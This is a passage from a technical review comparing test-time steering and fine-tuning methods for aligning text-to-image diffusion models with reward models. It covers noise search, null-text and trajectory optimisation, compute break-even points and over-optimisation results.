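and x_t follows the sampling path from z. The pretrained network already supplies the score ∇ log p_t(x_t), so this needs no additional model.

The substitute only loosely approximates the distance between images. MIRA calculates S(z_0) once, at the start, so that term has no gradient, and the penalty pushes S(z) upwards whether or not the new image resembles the original. Because the score is proportional to the network's noise estimate, the penalty discourages paths where the network estimates little noise, which may be why it helps against nearly black or blank pictures. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how tight the approximation is.

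Their experiments do suggest that MIRA reduces drift. They compared the optimised images with 900 from the pretrained model, using CMMD, a distance between sets of images based on CLIP features. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. When they rewarded darkness for a prompt about a white cat, DNO produced an almost completely black image, whereas MIRA kept the cat.

People in a 100-person study preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where both methods optimised the aesthetic score for simple animal prompts. They preferred MIRA's images in 56% of comparisons with DNO on Stable Diffusion XL, with HPS v2 as the reward, and in 63% of comparisons with ReNO on a one-step version of that generator. MIRA reached lower aesthetic scores than DNO, so people may have preferred its images partly because it optimised less. A larger α lowered the reward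 further and improved the match with the prompt, as one would expect from any penalty.

MIRA's advantage over other kinds of steering is less clear. With equal running time and the aesthetic score as the reward, its images won 53% of comparisons with best-of-50 but only 38% of those with DAS using eight particles. It did much better on brightness and darkness, winning 78–80% of comparisons with DAS. These tests used 45 short prompts, so the aesthetic results are uncertain.

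### Changing the null-text embedding

Noise is not the only input that a search can change. Text-to-image models usually run their network twice at each step, once with the prompt's embedding c and once with the embedding φ of an empty prompt, called the null-text embedding. Classifier-free guidance combines the two:

ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, φ) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, φ))

where s is the guidance strength. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* leaves the prompt alone and adjusts φ. At every denoising step, its method, Null-TTA, looks for a new embedding φ′ that maximises

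λ_1 · r(x̂_0) − λ_2 · [ b_t/(2(1 − b_t)(1 − a_t)) · ‖ε̃(φ′) − ε̃(φ)‖² + ‖φ′ − φ‖²/(2σ²) ]

Here λ_1 and λ_2 are weights, and σ sets how far the embedding may move. The first penalty is the KL divergence for one denoising step, much as in DPOK, and the second keeps the embedding close to the original. The penalties are strongest early in sampling, when the denoised prediction is least reliable, and the method makes more updates later. After each adjustment, it also draws several possible next images and keeps the one whose denoised prediction scores highest.

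Optimising the text embedding should limit exploitation because the network has learned to use text embeddings as descriptions, so changing one should alter the picture's content or style instead of adding meaningless noise patterns. The protection is incomplete because the optimised embedding need not correspond to any real text. Changing the embedding can also easily make every image glossier, so this approach offers no obvious defence against a reward model that overrates gloss.

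The next table shows the results of optimising PickScore with Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore is again on the scale that is 100 times smaller.

| | PickScore (the reward) | HPS v2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

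DNO reached a much higher PickScore than DAS but improved ImageReward far less and lowered the aesthetic score, a pattern consistent with over-optimisation. Null-TTA had the highest PickScore and the best held-out scores. This is stronger evidence of avoiding over-optimisation than a comparison in which the safer method optimises less. However, all these scores come from reward models, and only ImageReward isn't built on CLIP.

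### Searching only the low frequencies

In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) search only a small part of the starting noise. Coarse variations in the noise, which change slowly across the image, largely determine the composition, while fine variations of the same strength hardly affect it. Ye and colleagues derive an approximate law in which the effect of a change in the noise falls as a power of its spatial frequency. The image codes of Stable Diffusion XL imply an exponent of about −0.65, so a pattern 16 times as fine has about a sixth of the effect.

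Their method, SES, uses a wavelet transform to separate the coarse part of the noise from the fine part, then keeps the fine part fixed. With the default setting, this leaves one number in 256 to search, so a starting noise of 65,536 numbers has only 256 that can change. The search needs no gradients:

1. Draw a batch of coarse parts, at first from the standard Gaussian.
2. Combine each with the fixed fine part, generate the finished image and score it.
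3. Shift the mean and variance of the distribution towards those of the best candidates so far, and draw the next batch from it.

Ye and colleagues argue that this blocks the fine, barely visible patterns in the noise that gradient methods can exploit. That seems plausible for noise-like artefacts. But coarse noise controls layout and broad areas of colour, so a reward model that overrates centred subjects or saturated colours remains just as easy to exploit. After the first batch, no penalty keeps the coarse part close to Gaussian either.

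With 200 images per search, SES raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion XL from 5.22 to 6.55, compared with 6.35 for best-of-200. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised ImageReward from 1.02 to 1.79, compared with 1.67 for best-of-200. In an ablation with the aesthetic score, the same search reached 6.49 when it varied only the coarse part of the noise, 5.96 when it varied all the noise and 5.84 when it varied only the fine part. The main comparison judges each search by the reward it optimised, so it measures how efficiently the search raises that reward but not whether it avoids over-optimisation. A more efficient search could even increase over-optimisation, because it reaches a higher reward with the same number of images.

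### Optimising the whole trajectory

The most recent alternative, from November 2026, drops the requirement that changes pass through the diffusion network. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* treats the noise estimates ε_T, …, ε_1 as free variables, along with the starting noise. In common samplers, each step is a weighted sum,

x_{t−1} = c_t · x_t + d_t · ε_t

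with fixed numbers c_t and d_t. The finished image code is therefore a weighted sum of the starting noise and all the estimates. The reward gradient for each estimate is simply the gradient for the finished code multiplied by a constant, which makes it cheap to compute.

On its own, this is little different from editing the finished image along the reward gradient, and it should be very easy to exploit. The method, DTO, therefore runs the sampler again after each update and mixes the optimised estimate with a new one, ε′_t, from the pretrained network:

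ε̂_t = ε′_t + w_t · (ε_t − ε′_t)

In the first half of sampling, w_t is 1 − t/T, so it rises from 0 to about one half. In the second half it is 1, so the optimised estimates pass through unchanged. DTO repeats this ten times and returns the image with the highest reward.

The correction limits exploitation because the pretrained network reworks the early changes into realistic content. It does not protect the late steps, which settle the details. This may matter little in practice, since optimising only the late steps raised HPS v2 by 0.8 points, compared with 13.2 for the early ones.

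These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2 as the reward.

| | HPS v2 (the reward) | PickScore | CLIP | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 23.5 | 20.7 | 29.0 | 70.4 | 0.02 |
| Best of 20 | 28.1 | 21.5 | 30.2 | 78.0 | 0.64 |
| DNO | 33.7 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 76.7 | 0.59 |
| Editing only the finished image | 34.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 74.2 | 0.26 |
| DTO without the correction | 44.5 | 23.4 | 27.0 | 71.4 | −0.04 |
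| DTO | 40.8 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 79.2 | 0.70 |

Without the correction, DTO clearly over-optimised. It had the highest HPS v2 score, but ImageReward and the CLIP score fell below the pretrained model's. FID, measured against ordinary photographs, rose from 135 to 236, but was 131 with the correction. PickScore was the same with and without the correction, so a team that used it as the only held-out reward would have missed the over-optimisation.

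The corrected version beat best-of-20 on every score in about the same time, roughly 17 seconds per image, compared with 427 seconds for DNO. Two annotators who rated 50 images from each method also gave DTO the highest marks.

The results on Stable Diffusion 3 are less encouraging. Best-of-10 raised HPS v2 from 29.7 to 32.1 and ImageReward from 1.11 to 1.27. DTO raised HPS v2 to 43.8, a gain six times as large, but ImageReward reached only 1.29. The differences between DTO and best-of-10 in ImageReward and VQAScore were not statistically significant. PickScore rose further with DTO, but it shares its starting network with HPS v2. Most of the extra reward therefore seems to have brought very little improvement on the more independent measures, although none of the held-out scores fell below the pretrained model's.

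## When to steer at test time and when to fine-tune

Steering adds computation to every image, while fine-tuning requires a large amount of computation once, so which uses less overall depends mainly on how many images a developer wants from one generator with one reward. The two approaches also differ in which rewards they can use and how much they can change the output. Several recent methods combine them.

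### What an image costs

*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) reports the time per image for many methods, with HPS v2 as the reward and 50 denoising steps. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its fine-tuned versions each took 3 seconds. DAS took 25 seconds, FreeDoM took 120, and DyMO, a gradient guidance method from 2025, took 162. A noise search called ε-greedy, which tries four candidates in each of 20 rounds, took 250 seconds. On FLUX.1-dev, ordinary generation took 15 seconds, FreeDoM took 240, best-of-20 and DyMO took 300 each, and ε-greedy took 1,100.

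Some of these times depend on the implementation. The best-of-20 figure is 20 times 15 seconds, which assumes the candidates are generated one at a time. Generating them in parallel is faster but takes more memory, according to *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

Training needs more hardware than steering at test time. Xie and colleagues' method used 71 gigabytes of memory to train on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81 on FLUX. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward score for every training image. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on eight H100 processors for 300 rounds of 3,840 images, or about 1.15 million scored images. After training, the generator needs no reward scores.

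### The break-even point

If training takes T seconds of processor time, a steered image takes t_steer seconds and an image from the tuned generator takes t_tuned, then fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

N = T / (t_steer − t_tuned)

images. The next table applies this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the times and training costs that Xie and colleagues report. The time for best-of-4 is four times that of an ordinary image.

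| Steering method | Seconds per image | Images to repay HyperAlign (8 GPU-hours) | Images to repay AlignProp (12 GPU-hours) | Images to repay DanceGRPO (216 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 12 | 4,100 | 4,800 | 86,000 |
| DAS | 25 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| FreeDoM | 120 | 250 | 370 | 6,600 |
| DyMO | 162 | 180 | 270 | 4,900 |
| ε-greedy | 250 | 120 | 170 | 3,100 |

Steering is the better choice for an illustrator who wants fifty pictures, while a service that produces a million should fine-tune. The better choice is unclear across a wide range in between, because training and steering each vary more than tenfold in the compute they need.

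These figures are rough. The training times for AlignProp and DanceGRPO may come from other hardware or other generators, and none of the figures includes failed runs. Xie and colleagues calculate break-even points of 178 images for DyMO and 240 for FreeDoM. These are slightly too low because they leave out the time to generate images after training. Their totals for 1,000 steered images on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 66 hours with FreeDoM and 83 with DyMO, appear to use the FLUX timings by mistake. The Stable Diffusion timings give 33 and 45 hours, still far more than the roughly 9 hours HyperAlign needs, including training.

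Counting images lets us compare fine-tuning with best-of-4 despite differences in hardware. Best-of-4 generates three extra images for each one it keeps, so the 1.15 million training images in *Explicit Critic Guidance* equal the extra images needed for about 384,000 best-of-4 pictures. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a preference reward, training used only 384 images per round, which lowers the figure to 38,400. The true figures are probably higher, since these counts leave out the compute used to update the weights.

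### Changing the reward

The break-even point applies to one reward, one strength and one version of the generator. A developer who tries five KL weights with DanceGRPO uses 1,080 GPU-hours, so best-of-4 takes less total compute for up to 430,000 images. With steering, a user can choose a different reward or strength for each picture. Experiments therefore take little compute, but the user can also set the strength too high.

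Either route can use a reward without a gradient, since policy gradients, best-of-N, Feynman-Kac steering and Steepest Guidance need only scores.

Access to the reward at test time matters as much as its gradient. Most steering methods must run the reward model for every image, whereas a fine-tuned generator needs it only during training. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* notes that this rules out steering by rewards that are too slow, come from people, or are proprietary and unavailable to whoever runs the generator. Such rewards can still be used for fine-tuning, though scoring a million images with them may take too much time or money.

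### When good images are rare

If the pretrained model produces a good image with probability p, best-of-N needs roughly 0.7/p images for an even chance of finding one. That is 69 images when p is one in a hundred and 693 when p is one in a thousand, and the search must be repeated for every picture. Policy-gradient training also needs good images, but even when p is one in a thousand, a round of 3,840 images contains about four, and each round makes them more common.

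Without classifier-free guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.0002 for text accuracy, so there would have been almost no accurate samples to select at test time. After 300 rounds of training in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, it scored 0.59. But the starting score is artificially low because guidance was off. The same model scores 0.20 on GenEval without guidance and 0.63 with it, so training may have partly restored an ability the model already had.

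Placing objects correctly is a less extreme case. Training on GenEval with Flow-GRPO raised this generator's position score from 0.28 to 0.90. If every prompt had a 28% chance of success, using a perfect checker to pick the best of seven images would also score about 0.90. In practice, the chance varies by prompt, and generating more candidates doesn't help with a prompt that the generator never gets right.

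Being able to move far from the pretrained model helps only if the reward measures what that model lacks. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a position score of 0.04. Steering it with HPS v2 gave scores between 0.04 and 0.06, and the fine-tuned versions scored between 0.04 and 0.07.

### Comparisons on the same generator

Differences in image quality are harder to establish than differences in compute. The table gives more of Xie and colleagues' results. They used HPS v2 as the reward and held out ImageReward and the CLIP score as checks.

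| | SD 1.5: HPS v2 | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SD 1.5: CLIP | FLUX: HPS v2 | FLUX: ImageReward | FLUX: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.250 | 0.11 | 0.275 | 0.307 | 1.02 | 0.265 |
| Best of 20 | – | – | – | 0.311 | 1.12 | 0.267 |
| ε-greedy | 0.274 | 0.49 | 0.282 | 0.312 | 1.08 | 0.266 |
| FreeDoM | 0.278 | 0.44 | 0.282 | 0.297 | 0.84 | 0.267 |
| DyMO | 0.294 | 0.69 | 0.290 | 0.300 | 1.06 | 0.271 |
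| DanceGRPO | 0.293 | 0.69 | 0.275 | 0.353 | 1.14 | 0.234 |
| HyperAlign | 0.296 | 0.77 | 0.285 | 0.361 | 1.25 | 0.260 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DyMO and DanceGRPO reached almost the same reward and the same ImageReward. DyMO had the better CLIP score but took 54 times as long per image. On FLUX, both guidance methods ended with a lower HPS v2 than the pretrained model. DanceGRPO raised HPS v2 a great deal, but its CLIP score fell well below the pretrained model's, a likely sign of over-optimisation. The searches avoided this side effect but barely raised HPS v2.

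The settings clearly affected the results. In this comparison, DAS scored below the pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on every measure, although other teams have reported good results for it. HPS v2 scores differ by only a few hundredths, so a value of α that suits another reward could easily fail here. AlignProp hardly changed the generator, so its result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning by backpropagation can do.

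DTO greatly increased the reward on Stable Diffusion 3 but improved little else, and the same was true on Stable Diffusion XL. On GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts, DTO raised HPS v2 from 27.5 to 40.6, while best-of-10 reached 30.2. But the two methods had almost the same ImageReward (1.071 for DTO and 1.066 for best-of-10), and best-of-10 scored slightly higher on CLIP score and VQAScore. For a developer who distrusts the reward model, these results favour best-of-10, which is also simpler.

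*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* compares steering methods on generators already fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. During that training, a critic, which is a copy of the generator with an added output, learned to predict the final reward from the noisy image. The critic's gradient can then steer sampling without calling the reward model. With HPS v2.1 as the reward, critic guidance beat best-of-N on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, best-of-N beat critic guidance, and critic guidance beat sequential Monte Carlo. Guiding several candidates with the critic and keeping the best one gave the highest reward on both generators.

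Critic guidance produces only one image per prompt, but it saves less compute than this suggests because each step also needs a forward and a backward pass through a critic about as large as the generator. Such a step probably takes around three times as much compute as an ordinary one. The comparison measures only the reward being optimised, so it shows that steering can add to the reward gained from fine-tuning, but not that the images improved.

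### DAV: search, then train

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* combines the routes by using steering to find training images. Its method, DAV, repeats two stages:

1. **Search.** At each denoising step, the current generator proposes four candidates, shifted along the reward gradient where there is one. DAV picks one at random, weighted by predicted reward and corrected for the shift, much as in SMC.
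2. **Training.** The generator learns to reproduce the denoising paths that the search found, by making each of their steps more probable.

DAV's training stage minimises KL(found ‖ p_θ). Reward-weighted regression uses the same direction of KL divergence, which should preserve more variety than the reverse. DAV also discounts the reward early in sampling, when predictions are unreliable. With 50 steps and a discount of 0.9 per step, the reward starts at 0.6% of its full weight.

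All results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic score as the reward and simple animal prompts. The DDPO and DRaFT results come from each method's last checkpoint before collapse.

| | Aesthetic score (the reward) | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
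| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV with a KL penalty, plus search at test time | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

DRaFT and DAS reached exactly the same reward, but DAS, which steers at test time, scored far better on the other two measures. The equal rewards make this a fairer comparison than most, although DRaFT's ImageReward varied widely between its three runs. Fine-tuning with DAV and a KL penalty came close to the same reward and had a slightly better ImageReward than DAS, without needing a search during generation, but it lost some variety. So the poor results of DDPO and DRaFT seem to come from how they train rather than from fine-tuning itself.

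Repeating the search is essential to DAV. When the team trained only on images found by searching the original generator, the aesthetic score did not improve as it did with DAV. Each round of DAV searches from the updated generator, so it reaches images that the original rarely produces.

The same repetition weakens the link to the pretrained model, as it does in reward-weighted regression. Ignoring the discount, 100 exact rounds at α = 0.005 would target the tilted distribution for α = 0.00005. Only the version with a KL penalty counteracts this. DAV's good scores also took substantial compute, with 14 hours of training on eight RTX 3090 cards, or 112 GPU-hours.

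### HyperAlign: new adapters for each input

HyperAlign trains a hypernetwork, a second network that adjusts the generator for each picture. It receives the prompt, the noisy image and the step number, and outputs low-rank adapters, which are small corrections that the generator adds to the weight matrices of its attention layers. The generator's weights stay frozen. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that produces new adapters at every step takes 5 seconds per image. A version that produces them at only a few points during sampling takes 4 seconds, and one that produces them once at the start takes 3. The fastest version achieved about four-fifths of the slowest version's gain in HPS v2.

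Xie and colleagues attribute over-optimisation in fine-tuned generators partly to using the same weights for every input, but their ablation suggests that adapting to each input is not enough to prevent it. Their training maximises the reward of the denoised prediction and adds the usual denoising loss on images that people preferred in Pick-a-Pic. Without the denoising loss, HPS v2 rose from 0.296 to 0.313, but the CLIP score fell from 0.285 to 0.250, PickScore dropped slightly below the pretrained model's, and the images became saturated.

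The preference data therefore seem to provide most of the protection. PickScore was trained on the same collection, which makes it a weaker check. When HyperAlign used preferred images from another dataset, PickScore fell from 22.0 to 21.2, still above the pretrained model's 20.7. On FLUX, HyperAlign kept more variety than DanceGRPO (LPIPS of 0.497 against 0.466) but less than the pretrained model (0.538). HyperAlign needs about as much compute at test time as a fine-tuned model, but like fine-tuning, it requires another training run for each new reward.

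### DeRaDiff: choosing the KL strength after training

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, in *DeRaDiff*, address the cost of trying several KL weights. They train one aligned generator and then combine it with the pretrained one during sampling. If λ is the weight on the aligned generator, each denoising step samples from a distribution proportional to

p_aligned(x_{t−1} | x_t)^λ · p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t)^{1−λ}

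When both steps are Gaussian with the same variance, this is another Gaussian with mean λ·μ_aligned + (1 − λ)·μ_pre. Mixing this way is easiest to justify for finished images. If the aligned generator has learned p_pre · exp(r/α)/Z exactly, the mixture is proportional to p_pre · exp(λr/α), the tilted distribution for α/λ. Setting λ = 0.5 therefore doubles the weight on staying close to the pretrained model. Mixing step by step only approximates this, but Manujith and colleagues report that the results closely match those of generators trained from scratch at other strengths, on several measures of image quality and prompt faithfulness.

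Adjusting the strength λ at test time takes little compute, which makes it easy to look for the point where over-optimisation begins. But it can't fully undo damage from the original fine-tuning run. Suppose the pretrained model produces two kinds of image equally often, and fine-tuning accidentally reduces one of them to one in a million. At λ = 0.5, that kind still appears only once in a thousand images.

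The usefulness of adjusting the KL strength is disputed. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar rewards, so the penalty mainly delayed it. If so, changing λ would do little more than picking an earlier checkpoint. Passaro and colleagues found that, at equal reward, a higher KL weight gave less drift and more variety. Their measurements are stronger evidence than a visual comparison, but both results could be right, because a generator can keep more variety and still exploit the same error.

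### Steering a large model with a small one

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, from September 2026, fine-tunes a small generator and uses the result to steer a large one. At each step its method, AlignGraft, runs the large model and both versions of the small model on the same noisy image, then samples with the velocity

v_large + w · (v_small,tuned − v_small,pre)

The small model's before-and-after difference represents what training changed, and w sets how strongly to apply it. The target is

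p_large(x) · ( p_small,tuned(x) / p_small,pre(x) )^w

up to normalisation. If the small model learned its tilted distribution for α exactly, the ratio is proportional to exp(r/α), and the target is the large model's own tilted distribution for α/w. Following the velocity formula reaches this target only approximately, for much the same reason as with DeRaDiff.

The method runs no reward model during sampling and needs no gradients. If computation is proportional to parameter count, steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion parameters) with two copies of Medium (2.5 billion each) takes about 60% more computation than ordinary sampling. If all three models are the same size, it takes three times as much.

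Steering with a Medium model trained on GenEval raised the Large model's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the trained Medium model's 0.93. The Large model's position score rose from 0.28 to 0.91. When the Medium model was trained on PickScore instead, steering raised the Large model's HPS v2.1 score from 0.307 to 0.336, slightly above the trained Medium model's 0.332. The method also worked between two versions of FLUX, where it transferred 70% of the gain in HPS. The models must share a latent space, so models from one family can't be used to steer a model from another.

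AlignGraft can still over-optimise. As w increased, most scores rose and then fell, and preference and object rewards peaked at a w between about 2 and 4. At high w, the PickScore pair produced gaudy, high-contrast colours and the GenEval pair reduced scenes to objects on plain white. These are familiar exploits of the two rewards, so the small model evidently passes on the reward model's errors along with its useful preferences. However, PickScore also fell at high w when the pair had trained on PickScore. A fall in the optimised reward is a failure of optimisation, perhaps because the sampler has left the range where the small model's predictions are reliable. The curves are therefore hard to read as a measure of over-optimisation alone.
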